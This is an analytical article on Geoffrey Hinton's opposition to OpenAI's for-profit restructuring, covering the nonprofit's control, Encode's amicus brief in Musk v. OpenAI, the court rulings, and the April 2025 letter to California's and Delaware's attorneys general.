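# Geoffrey Hinton's opposition to OpenAI's for-profit restructuring

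## OpenAI's nonprofit control, the plan to end it, and Hinton's earlier criticism

Geoffrey Hinton is a computer scientist at the University of Toronto whose research on artificial neural networks laid the groundwork for modern AI. He resigned from Google in 2023 to speak freely about the technology's dangers, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield. He then supported two attempts to stop OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, from changing its legal structure. On 29 December 2024, the youth-led advocacy group Encode (2024) released a statement by Hinton supporting its amicus brief (a written argument to the court from an outsider to the case) in Elon Musk's federal lawsuit against OpenAI. In April 2025, he signed an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware from Not for Private Gain (2025), a coalition of legal scholars, AI researchers, nonprofit groups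 and former OpenAI employees. Both groups wanted the charity that controlled OpenAI's business to keep that control.

### A charity in charge of a company

OpenAI began as a charity with no owners. Its certificate of incorporation, dated 8 December 2015, created a Delaware nonprofit corporation that issues no stock and is "not organized for the private gain of any person". The certificate is included in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which registered it as a charity in California. All the corporation's property is "irrevocably dedicated" to its purposes, and if it winds up, whatever remains after its debts are paid must go to another nonprofit or to a government.

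OpenAI's stated purpose has changed since 2015, when it was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology for the public's benefit, and to open-source that technology "when applicable". It did not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The wording at the centre of the later dispute, which Not for Private Gain quoted, dates from an amended certificate of April 2020: the purpose is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Read literally, this does not oblige OpenAI to build AGI. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, had acknowledged as much in a 2019 interview: "The true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI."

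The OpenAI Charter is a separate public statement of the principles by which OpenAI means to pursue its mission. OpenAI (2018) presented it to Congress that April as "recently published". In it, OpenAI declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", a fiduciary duty being a legal duty to act for someone else's benefit or for a set purpose. OpenAI also made a stop-and-assist commitment, promising that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it, because a late race might leave no time for safety precautions. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, and the Charter doesn't assign anyone outside OpenAI to decide whether a rival qualifies.

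OpenAI made its next change because it needed more money. By its own later count, it had raised about $137 million in cash donations, and in 2019 it estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion. That March, OpenAI (2019) announced a subsidiary, OpenAI LP, that could take investment but pay out only a limited return. The first investors' returns were capped at 100 times their investment, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Anything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit.

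The nonprofit ran the subsidiary through a wholly owned manager company. Only a minority of the nonprofit's board could hold a financial stake in the business, and only members without one could vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. The company's paperwork opened with a purple box stating that the mission came first, even at the expense of investors' stakes. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025) says investors also learned that the company might never make a profit and had no obligation to. The nonprofit controlled the business, held a capped stake that it had received in exchange for assets, and had the right to everything above the caps.

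The certificate binds the nonprofit's directors under corporate law, but the Charter is a published list of principles that became legally enforceable only through contracts. In a follow-up letter that May, Not for Private Gain (2025) cited the for-profit company's operating agreement, under which the company's duty to the mission and to the Charter's principles takes "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". Investors and employees signed agreements to the same effect. OpenAI also told the federal government in a tax filing that it had required the partnership agreement to rank charitable purposes above maximising profits. These commitments were all in one company's documents, so if a new corporation with ordinary shares replaced that company, the Charter would lose its contractual force unless someone wrote it into the new documents.

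The agreements behind the structure that OpenAI adopted in October 2025 require the new company to adopt the Charter, which contains the stop-and-assist promise. But *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which sets out the ideas that guide OpenAI's work, does not include that promise. In the closest passage, OpenAI expects that it will sometimes need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further, which is much weaker than a promise to stop competing. In September 2026, Not for Private Gain (2026) was still asking the company to confirm that the commitment stood.

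### The plan of December 2024

On 27 December 2024, OpenAI published the plan that Hinton opposed two days later (OpenAI, 2024). The for-profit subsidiary would become a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public benefit. That benefit would be OpenAI's mission. The PBC would issue ordinary shares, which OpenAI said it needed to raise enough capital. *OpenAI considers morphing into a for-profit business that risks triggering Elon Musk* (Ghaffary, 2024) described the proposed structure that day as "a more conventional money-making corporation alongside a nonprofit arm".

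Under the announced plan, the PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", so the nonprofit would no longer be in charge. The nonprofit would exchange its economic interest for shares, at a value set by independent financial advisers, and would hire staff for charitable work in fields "such as health care, education, and science". OpenAI expected it to become one of the best-resourced nonprofits in history. The announcement did not mention the Charter or specify who would own AGI if the company built it.

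Both organisations would formally keep the mission, but their directors' duties to it could differ in practice. For the charity, the leading Delaware case is *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991). In the passages that Not for Private Gain relied on, the state's supreme court held that people who control a charity with a limited purpose have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". An action that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to those goals is ultra vires, meaning beyond the corporation's legal powers. The charity's directors may let a subsidiary earn money and may consider investors' wishes where that helps the mission, but they may not favour investors over the mission. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same point to the Senate in May 2023: "The Nonprofit's principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors."

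Section 362(a) of Delaware's corporation law, as OpenAI summarised it for California's attorney general, instead requires a PBC's directors to balance the public benefit, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the interests of shareholders. If a model were ready for release but its safety tests were incomplete, directors under either rule could delay it, but only the PBC's directors could count shareholders' need for revenue as one reason to release it and still fulfil their duty. Not for Private Gain noted that a PBC director elected by the nonprofit would owe the same balancing duty as one elected by investors.

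Enforcement differs even more. A state attorney general can take a charity's directors to court on the public's behalf, but only significant shareholders can sue to enforce a PBC's public benefit. According to Not for Private Gain, there is no reported case of any shareholder doing so in the more than ten years since Delaware passed the law. The April letter also warned that the only people able to sue would be shareholders with strong financial reasons to favour profit. That is slightly overstated, because under the December plan the nonprofit would itself have been a large shareholder and could presumably have sued to protect the mission. But suing over whether directors struck a reasonable balance would still have given it much less power than running the company.

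### Why two attorneys general had a say

Unlike a business corporation, a charity of OpenAI's kind has no shareholders to challenge its directors, and its beneficiaries are the public at large, so American law makes state attorneys general responsible for overseeing it. Delaware had a claim to oversee OpenAI's nonprofit because it was incorporated there, and *Oberly* "unambiguously places" the protection of beneficiaries with that state's attorney general, at the time Kathleen Jennings. California also had a claim because OpenAI worked and held its charitable assets there. State law gives its attorney general, Rob Bonta, primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts, which are legal obligations to use assets only for the charitable purpose for which they were given. OpenAI had sent its 2017 filing to his office's registry from an address in Mountain View.

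OpenAI disputed some of this in its May 2025 letter to Bonta, a reply to a petition from a different group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations. It denied that it had breached any "purported charitable trust". It also noted disagreements about the scope of his authority and about whether California or Delaware law applied, but declined to argue them while it was cooperating with both states' attorneys general. The attorneys general were still in a strong position, since a company seeking billions from investors could hardly close a deal under threat of a suit from either state.

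The attorneys general had authority over the nonprofit's board, and over the business only because that board controlled it. This limit made the December plan more serious. Once control passed to the PBC, the attorneys general could still have supervised how the charity spent its money and voted its shares, but short of a crime, they would have had no direct authority over a PBC board that put profit ahead of purpose.

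### Hinton on Altman and on shareholders

Hinton had publicly criticized OpenAI's leadership well before the plan appeared. At a virtual press conference on 8 October 2024, hours after learning of his Nobel Prize, he thanked his mentors and students and added: "I'm particularly proud of the fact that one of my students fired Sam Altman." *New Nobel Prize winner, AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton, says he's proud* (Hetzner, 2024) identified the student as Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, who had joined three other members of the nonprofit's board in dismissing Altman in November 2023. Sutskever soon regretted the decision, and Altman returned within days.

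Asked to explain, Hinton said that OpenAI had set out to develop AGI and make sure it was safe, but that over time Altman had proved "much less concerned with safety than with profits". He called this unfortunate. OpenAI answered, in a statement that appears in ABC News' *AI is having its Nobel moment*, that it was "proud of delivering the most capable and safest AI systems" and that they safely served hundreds of millions of people each week. The exchange settles little. Hinton gave a general verdict without citing a decision of Altman's to support it, and OpenAI replied with a general assurance. Nor was he a neutral observer: he was praising his own former student, and an hour later he was celebrating at the headquarters of Google, his old employer and OpenAI's competitor. (The University of Toronto's *In his words*, a write-up of the press conference, leaves the remark out.)

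Sam Altman's dismissal in November 2023, which Hinton had praised, was the most dramatic use the nonprofit's board ever made of its control over the business. Its quick reversal showed how hard it was to exercise that control against a popular chief executive. Under the December 2024 plan, the nonprofit would have lost that control.

Hinton's remark about Altman reflected a broader view of companies, which he had voiced since leaving Google. In a May 2023 Guardian interview, quoted at length in Royle's *'Godfather of A.I.' says Elon Musk and the White House have asked* (2023), he said that he was a socialist and that Google was behaving as responsibly as anyone could expect within a capitalist system. The problem, he said, was that "it's legally obliged to maximize utility for its shareholders", which is not the same as maximising it for everyone. He later repeated the argument on Alex Kantrowitz's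 Big Technology Podcast, saying that companies must by law try to maximise profits, "as opposed to legally required to not wipe out" human beings (transcript in CEOInterviews, *Geoffrey Hinton on corporate responsibility*). This time he qualified the claim with "as I understand it", and he was speaking of big publicly listed companies.

The hedge was wise, because even in an ordinary Delaware corporation, courts leave directors wide latitude over how and how fast to pursue profit. For OpenAI as it stood in 2024, the claim was wrong, since the company had no duty to make a profit and a contractual duty to put the mission first. The claim is also too strong for a PBC, whose directors must weigh shareholders' interests but need not maximise them. A company can also write stricter duties into its certificate, as OpenAI's new PBC did in October 2025. Under its agreement with the California Department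 of Justice (2025), its board must consider only the mission on safety and security issues. A narrower version of Hinton's legal complaint would be accurate. The December plan would have replaced directors who had to put the mission first with directors who could weigh it against other interests.

He has also made a version of the argument that does not depend on the law. In remarks that appear in the newsletter essay *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, he described OpenAI's rival Anthropic as "caught in a bind" because it must raise money to compete, which makes its original goal hard to keep. Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded over safety concerns, is itself a PBC. That pressure can affect a PBC whatever its directors' formal duties are, and it can affect a charity's subsidiary too. By OpenAI's account, the investors in its latest funding rounds made their money conditional on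 a change of structure while the nonprofit was still in full control.

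## The December 2024 statement backing Encode's brief in Musk v. OpenAI

Hinton's first intervention was a three-sentence statement in the press release that Encode put out on 29 December 2024. He said that OpenAI had begun as "an explicitly safety-focused non-profit", had made safety promises in its Charter, and had gained tax and other benefits from its nonprofit status. He concluded that letting it "tear all of that up when it becomes inconvenient" would send "a very bad message" to others in the field. He did not mention Musk, Altman or human extinction, and he made no legal argument.

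Hinton did not sign anything that reached the judge. Encode's lawyers had submitted the brief two days earlier, on 27 December, with the *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024), and only they and Encode put their names to it. The brief does not name Hinton, though he was one of the "recent winners of Nobel Prizes for their work on AI" it mentions as having signed a statement on the risk of extinction. The headline of SiliconANGLE's *Encode and the 'godfather of AI' join Elon Musk's bid* (2025) therefore overstated his role, since he had only publicly endorsed an outside group's argument about one part of one motion.

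### What Encode asked the court to do

Musk sued in August 2024. That November he asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers for a preliminary injunction, a court order that stops a party from acting until the court decides the case. His AI company, xAI, was a fellow plaintiff. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) lists the motion's four requests. Three sought to stop OpenAI from sharing directors or sensitive information with Microsoft, doing business with companies in which the defendants had a financial stake, and discouraging its investors from funding rivals such as xAI. The fourth, the only one Encode supported, sought to stop OpenAI from converting to a for-profit or transferring important assets.

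Musk's side consented to the brief. OpenAI and Microsoft did not, and Law360's list of filings includes a written opposition from Microsoft. Encode declared that no party's lawyer had written any of the brief and that only Encode and its lawyers had paid for it. *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, a pseudonymous post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the judge admitted Encode's brief and another from Delaware's attorney general. Admitting a brief meant only that she was willing to consider its argument. She later rejected a brief from twelve former OpenAI employees because it contained factual assertions and did not help with the legal issues.

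### Encode's case for an injunction

To win an injunction, Musk had to show that he was likely to succeed at trial and likely to suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, that the balance of fairness favoured him, and that an injunction would serve the public interest. Federal courts in California let a strong showing on one point make up for a weaker one on another. Encode addressed only the public interest, which a judge may weigh when an injunction would affect people outside the case.

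Encode argued that AI safety is such an interest. It cited the extinction statement, which Altman had also signed, and opinion polls. In a Pew survey from late 2023, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 10% were more excited than concerned. In a poll by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, 86% of voters believed that AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe. Encode added that existing problems such as disinformation and biased algorithms support its point even for people who don't accept the risk of extinction. These arguments are plausible but do little for Encode's case, because the polls measured worry about AI, not opinions on whether a charity should control OpenAI.

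The argument therefore depends mostly on Encode's claim that the restructuring would make AI less safe. Encode pointed to the duty of a public benefit corporation's directors to balance competing interests, and to section 365(b) of Delaware's corporation law, under which the public-benefit provisions do not give those directors a duty to the people who stand to benefit. Encode said OpenAI's declared fiduciary duty to humanity would "evaporate".

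Encode also named two safeguards that it expected to disappear. One was the stop-and-assist commitment. Encode asked how a company that has to seek returns for investors could legally stop competing with a rival and start helping it. This is too strong if it means that the law would forbid it, because a PBC's directors may sometimes put the public benefit ahead of profit, and OpenAI's new company did have to adopt the Charter in October 2025. But Encode was right to point out that OpenAI had not explained in December 2024 how the promise would survive.

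The other safeguard was the nonprofit board's apparent power to cancel investors' equity. OpenAI had disclosed it two weeks earlier, when it published old messages to show that Musk had once wanted a for-profit. In a text from October 2022, Altman wrote that the capped-profit structure "also lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety". If the power worked as he described, the nonprofit would lose it by giving up control of the company. Encode relied on the text message and did not cite a clause in the company's agreements that created the power or set its conditions.

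Encode's last argument was that control over the companies that develop AGI is itself an asset of the charity, and that no buyer could pay enough for it. The argument relied on OpenAI's own statements. OpenAI advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation" because nobody knows what role money will play after AGI, and Altman had said that AGI would "get built exactly once". If both statements are true, a payment in dollars or shares might be worthless just when control mattered most.

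This argument depends on those forecasts. If several companies build AGI, or nobody does for decades, control of OpenAI can be priced like control of any other firm. Taken literally, the argument also implies that the board must keep control even if investors would then refuse to fund the company, but controlling a bankrupt laboratory would not help the nonprofit protect anyone. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that a large budget for health care and education is a poor substitute for a say in how the company builds AGI, because the nonprofit exists to ensure that AGI benefits humanity.

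### Testing Hinton's reasons

Hinton was right that OpenAI had made safety promises. In its Charter, OpenAI committed to doing the research needed to make AGI safe, to spreading that research across the field, and to stop competing with and start assisting any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. It used similar language in two government filings that Encode quoted. In its 2017 California registration, it said it wanted to help the world build "safe AI technology", and in its 2022 federal tax return, it gave its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity". Hinton's phrase "explicitly safety-focused" is less accurate for OpenAI's founding document, whose purpose clause does not mention safety.

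The promises Hinton cited also had little to do with Musk's legal claim, which depended on what Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman had told Musk while he was donating. OpenAI published the Charter only after Musk left in February 2018, so a court could have found that OpenAI was breaking the Charter's promises and still ruled against him.

American law gives charities two main tax advantages. A charity generally pays no income tax on what it earns from its charitable work, and donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. A donor taxed at 37%, the top federal rate since 2018, can save $370,000 in tax by giving $1 million. The gift then costs the donor $630,000, and the public in effect pays the rest.

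OpenAI's website listed about $130.5 million in total donations, though OpenAI later counted $137 million. If donors had deducted all of the smaller sum at 37%, they would have saved about $48 million in tax. This is an illustration, not an estimate of the government's loss. A grant from a private foundation, for example, brings no new deduction of this kind, while donors who give shares that have risen in value can save more than the calculation implies. The "other benefits" are harder to quantify, but they plausibly include the donations themselves and the trust people place in a charity.

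OpenAI did benefit from its nonprofit status, but that alone did not oblige it to keep the same structure permanently. A charity can generally sell an asset at a fair price if the proceeds remain dedicated to its charitable purpose, and under the December plan the nonprofit was to receive shares in exchange for its economic interest. Past tax relief gives the public good reason to insist that the price be fair and that the money serve that purpose. Hinton also needed OpenAI's safety promises to justify insisting that the nonprofit keep control.

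Gonzalez Rogers went further in her March 2025 order, agreeing with Musk's lawyers that "significant and irreparable harm" occurs when the public's money funds a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit. That passage is the closest the court came to Hinton's point about tax. Rose Chan Loui, a nonprofit law specialist at UCLA whom Encode had listed as an expert who could comment on its brief, thought the judge was sympathetic to Musk's case. But in a podcast interview quoted in *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, she said that the part about federal tax benefits "doesn't really make sense" to her. One difficulty is that lost tax is money, and courts usually regard harm as irreparable only when money cannot make up for it.

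Hinton's warning about a bad message is a prediction about how other AI developers would behave. He did not spell out his reasoning, but presumably, if a company can use a charity's promises to attract donors and staff and then drop them when they become inconvenient, other developers will learn that they can break such promises without consequence, and the public will learn to ignore them. Strict enforcement could also discourage founders from making such promises. A founder who sees OpenAI held to its promises might instead start with an ordinary company or a PBC, as Musk did with xAI in 2023. Hinton offered no evidence about which effect would be larger. His prediction is more convincing for companies that have already made promises than for future ones.

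### The objection that he was helping Musk

An injunction would have helped Musk, a competitor of OpenAI, whatever Hinton's reasons for wanting one. William Savitt, who led OpenAI's defence, later called the lawsuit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor" (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026). Some evidence supported him. OpenAI had produced material implying that Musk once considered turning it into a for-profit himself. In February 2025, the week after the hearing on his motion, Musk and a group of buyers offered $97.375 billion for all of OpenAI's assets, and Gonzalez Rogers remarked that the offer undermined his claim of irreparable harm. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta, another rival, had also asked California's attorney general to block the conversion.

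A competitor's motives do not make an argument false, though, and Encode kept some distance from Musk by supporting only the request about the restructuring and staying out of the dispute over investors, in which xAI had the most direct interest. Hinton is also unlikely to have acted out of loyalty to Musk. In early March 2025, he wrote on X that the Royal Society should expel Musk because of the damage he was doing to American scientific institutions, though that was two months after the statement for Encode and cannot prove Hinton's motives in December.

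It is unclear whether an injunction would have made AI safer. If it had reduced investment in OpenAI, competitors such as xAI, Google and Meta would have been in a stronger position, and no charity controlled them. The effect on safety would have depended partly on how careful those companies were, which neither Hinton's statement nor Encode's brief addressed.

OpenAI came to suspect that Musk was behind some of its critics. In October 2025 Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI for documents. He said OpenAI wanted his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees, at a time when Encode was working on a California AI safety bill. He denied that Musk funded Encode and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied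 that Encode had sided with Musk in court and that this raised legitimate questions. Encode's declaration to the court covered only who paid for the brief, so it did not rule out wider funding from Musk. But filing a public brief supporting part of his motion is weak evidence of such funding, and a request for messages with legislators goes well beyond the question of funding.

### The judge's "toss-up"

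On 4 March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers, of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, refused all four of Musk's requests. She turned down the three that did not concern the restructuring because the plaintiffs lacked evidence or standing (the legal right to bring the claim). On the restructuring, she had to consider whether Musk's donations, which she put at more than $44 million, had created a contract or a charitable trust. No gift agreement existed, so Musk relied largely on emails. In June 2015 Altman had described his plans for a nonprofit "for the good of the world", and Musk had replied, "Agree on all." In September 2017 Musk threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless his co-founders made a firm commitment to stay, and told them to continue as a nonprofit or do something on their own. Altman answered that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" The judge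 found the emails "highly suggestive", but she weighed them against evidence of Musk's own interest in a for-profit and called his chance of success a "toss-up", which was not enough for an injunction.

The judge treated the other parts of the test as dependent on whether a trust existed, so they could not save this request either. She wrote that if a trust did exist, preventing a breach would be in the public interest. Encode's argument about the public interest therefore could not win the injunction by itself. The judge cited neither Encode's brief nor the Charter, and she based her discussion of the public interest on OpenAI's certificates of incorporation. She may have found the brief useful, but nothing in her reasoning shows that she did.

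Some readers nevertheless saw the order as good news for Musk. Joe Grundfest, an emeritus law professor at Stanford, told Local News Matters that it "clearly signals that the court sees potential merit in Musk's claim". *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, written by a non-lawyer, argues in reply to similar readings by other commentators that the favourable passages apply only if a trust existed and OpenAI breached it. The order's wording supports that narrower interpretation. Still, the judge is unlikely to have thought the claim hopeless, because she offered to try it in autumn 2025, citing the public interest as one reason, when she expected the full case to take until 2027 or 2028.

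### A verdict about dates

OpenAI completed a revised version of the restructuring in October 2025, so it was too late to prevent it when the trial began in April 2026. Musk now wanted damages for OpenAI's charitable arm and Altman's removal from its board, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He also asked the court to undo the for-profit structure. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had supported Encode's brief alongside Hinton, was due to testify for Musk. When Musk's lawyer asked what Russell could discuss, the judge said that existential risk, the danger that most concerned Encode, was outside the scope of the trial.

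On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and had filed in August 2024, so the outcome depended on when the alleged breach took place and when he learned of it. According to the Daily Journal, OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion and OpenAI removed its caps on profit. The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

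Savitt called the decision "substantive", while Musk dismissed it as "a calendar technicality". Musk was right that nobody had ruled on the merits. The jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form, so the court never decided whether a charitable trust existed or whether OpenAI had breached one. But the jurors' answer settled a question of fact, and appeals courts are reluctant to overturn such findings.

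Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In the post, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, he warned of "a precedent to loot charities". Hinton had a similar worry about a bad message, but to AI developers rather than donors. Musk's warning exaggerates the ruling. The court held that one donor had waited too long to sue, which does not make it lawful to strip a charity of its assets. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had never needed Musk's lawsuit to act, because their authority over the nonprofit came from state charity law. That authority did not depend on what Altman had told Musk or when Musk found out.

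## The April 2025 letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware

In April 2025, Hinton signed a letter to Rob Bonta and Kathleen Jennings, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could stop OpenAI's plan without Musk's involvement. According to Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, its main authors were Page Hedley, a lawyer who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, Sunny Gandhi of Encode, and Tyler Whitmer, the founder of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, who had also signed Encode's brief. They sent the letter on 17 April, six weeks after the judge denied Musk's request for an injunction. They delivered it to OpenAI's board on the evening of 22 April, as NBC DFW reported, and published it the next day.

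Ten signatories, including Hedley, had worked at OpenAI. Seven came from law schools, among them Lawrence Lessig of Harvard and Michael Dorff of UCLA, who has written a book on public benefit corporations. AI researchers such as Stuart Russell and Margaret Mitchell also signed, as did civil-society groups and three Nobel laureates: Hinton and the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz. Hart's expertise is the most relevant of the three, since much of his work concerns who should have the final say in situations a contract did not foresee. Hinton was one of more than thirty signatories, and there is no sign that he helped write the letter.

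Hinton explained why he signed in a statement quoted in Associated Press' *Ex-OpenAI workers ask California and Delaware AGs to block for-profit conversion* (2025). He said he liked OpenAI's mission and wanted the company to carry it out "instead of enriching their investors". He was also happy to see an effort "that does not involve Elon Musk". On 28 April he posted on X that he wanted to stop OpenAI from "completely gutting" its mission (reproduced in Benzinga, 2025). He called AGI "the most important and potentially dangerous technology of our time". He wrote that OpenAI had been right that AGI "merits strong structures and incentives", and was wrong to change them now.

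The letter let Hinton oppose the restructuring without supporting a competitor's motion, though some signatories had ties to Musk's case. According to *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025), five of the former OpenAI employees who signed had also joined a brief supporting Musk, which Lessig filed for them and the judge later rejected. Hedley told the Associated Press that others were "understandably cynical" about Musk. The organisers later said that no signatory worked for an OpenAI competitor and that they had taken no money from one. Hinton did not sign their follow-up letter in May, but in August he signed another that asked OpenAI for more transparency, as Encode (2025) announced.

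### From the mission to the price of control

The signatories based their argument on the mission stated in the charity's certificate of incorporation. They argued that building AGI is only a means to that mission, so the company must put the mission first whenever the two conflict. They pointed out that, under OpenAI's Charter, the mission counts as fulfilled if OpenAI's work helps someone else achieve it. They also collected statements by OpenAI's founders, such as Altman's 2017 remark that "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders". These statements may carry little legal weight in Delaware, where courts look beyond a certificate's plain meaning only if the wording is ambiguous. California courts are more willing to consider them.

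The plain wording of the 2020 certificate favours the signatories anyway. The certificate, which the *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) reproduces, treats research as one way to serve OpenAI's purpose: "including by conducting and/or funding artificial intelligence research". OpenAI's lawyers blurred the difference between the purpose and the means in the *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), which at one point gives the mission as "to develop AGI that benefits all of humanity". Under that wording, a company that stopped building AGI would have given up its mission, but under the certificate it might still be fulfilling it.

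Not for Private Gain next argued that nonprofit control protects the purpose. In 2019, Greg Brockman said OpenAI had not become a PBC because it "needed to custom-write rules", including a fiduciary duty to the Charter, capped returns and full control by the nonprofit. OpenAI had therefore passed over the legal form it now wanted because that form lacked these protections. The letter identified six safeguards in the existing structure and compared them with the December 2024 plan.

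| Safeguard | Before the plan | Under the December 2024 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Profit comes second to the charitable purpose | Yes | No |
| Leaders have a fiduciary duty to the purpose, which the attorneys general can enforce | Yes | No |
| Investors' profits have a cap, and the nonprofit owns the excess | Yes | Reportedly no |
| OpenAI commits to a majority-independent board | Yes | Unknown |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit, for humanity's benefit | Yes | No by default |
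| OpenAI keeps the stop-and-assist commitment | Yes | Unknown |

The first two losses followed from the plan and Delaware law. The others in the right-hand column are inferred from press reports, legal defaults and OpenAI's silence, so they are possible losses to the public that OpenAI had not necessarily decided on. The fifth safeguard would have mattered most if OpenAI succeeded in building AGI. Its contract with Microsoft gave Microsoft no rights to AGI, so the nonprofit could have offered cheap access to the technology or even handed it to a government. Under the plan, the PBC would presumably have owned AGI instead.

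Finally, the signatories argued that no price could justify selling control. Encode had reached the same conclusion partly by arguing that money might be worthless after AGI. The signatories relied more on charity law, under which a charity must use its assets for its own purpose, however worthwhile another use might be. They cited a 2002 case in which Pennsylvania's attorney general sued to stop a charitable trust from selling its controlling stake in Hershey Foods. The court found that even a premium for control would be inadequate. That ruling does not bind courts in California or Delaware, but the comparison helps the signatories, because the Hershey trust used the chocolate company to fund a school, whereas control over how a company builds AGI is close to OpenAI's central purpose.

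### The Manhattan Project comparison

The signatories argued against the exchange by asking the attorneys general to imagine a charity whose mission is to make nuclear technology safe and beneficial. In 1943 it controls the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, and it sells that control to a company so that it can pursue other good works. The charity would be richer, but it would have given up its best chance to fulfil its mission. The analogy works well against the December plan, because OpenAI did not say that the nonprofit's new charitable work would help make AGI safe.

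The comparison is weaker as proof that no price could be enough, because the Manhattan Project turned out to have no close competitor, while OpenAI has several. OpenAI justified ending the profit caps by saying that there were now "many great AGI companies", in a passage that Not for Private Gain (2025) quoted in its follow-up. If so, a charity that controls one of them cannot ensure that AGI is safe, and might achieve more by spending a large enough sum elsewhere. Obsolete suggested a truly independent charity with $150 billion that would lobby for binding limits on every developer.

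The imagined charity also has an easier choice than OpenAI's nonprofit did. The US government paid for the Manhattan Project, so the charity would not have to consider whether keeping control would deprive the project of funding. The signatories could reply that OpenAI had not proposed anything like a $150 billion safety lobby or shown that it needed to give up control to raise money. Those objections are enough to reject the December plan, but they do not rule out every possible sale.

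### OpenAI's reasons for restructuring

OpenAI's main reason for restructuring was to raise money. In December 2024, it said that large companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI and that it needed more capital than it had imagined. In its May 2025 letter to Bonta, it said that GPT-3, released in 2020, had needed more than 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1 two years earlier. Google had committed $75 billion to AI, and Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion that year. OpenAI argued that if it could not keep up, companies without a charitable mission would build AGI instead.

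The signatories answered that OpenAI had deliberately accepted competitive disadvantages, and that its position in the race matters to the mission only if humanity is better off when OpenAI wins, which they doubted. They cited reports that OpenAI had rushed safety tests, not given its AGI safety team the promised 20% of computing power, and lobbied privately against regulation it supported in public.

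All of this happened while the nonprofit was in control, which raises the question of how much that control mattered. The signatories responded in a footnote that if OpenAI breaks its commitment to the charitable purpose, the attorneys general should enforce the commitment, because removing it would leave nothing to enforce. That is a fair answer, but it means that nonprofit control in 2025 was valuable mostly for what a stronger board or a determined attorney general might do with it.

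OpenAI's second reason was that investors wanted ordinary shares. It told Bonta that many potential investors had turned down recent funding rounds because of its structure. Yet it had just secured a $40 billion round at a $300 billion valuation under the old structure, partly by promising to change it. NBC DFW reported that OpenAI could lose up to $10 billion of that if it did not restructure by the end of 2025. Booth put the amount at half the round in *OpenAI Wants to Go For-Profit. Experts Say Regulators Should Step In*.

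Luigi Zingales, a University of Chicago economist who signed the letter, argued that capping returns at 100 times an investment hardly limits fundraising. But that cap applied to the first investors. According to the *Petition for Attorney General Action*, Microsoft had invested $13 billion and its profits were apparently capped at $92 billion, about seven times its investment. An optimistic investor could expect to reach a cap that low.

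The signatories' better answer was that the profit caps and nonprofit control are separate. OpenAI could offer ordinary shares and still leave the charity in charge, and it had not explained why it needed to change both. Hedley told Jones (2025), in *Law experts, former employees push to stop OpenAI's nonprofit structure change*, that if investors' real complaint was that the mission came first, "that's too bad". OpenAI's next plan supported the signatories' argument, because it kept the nonprofit in control while giving investors ordinary stock. OpenAI announced the plan on 5 May, less than three weeks after they sent the letter. SoftBank, which had led the $40 billion round, did not object. Its finance chief said that "nothing has really changed", according to Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*. His reaction may also mean that the nonprofit was keeping weaker control.

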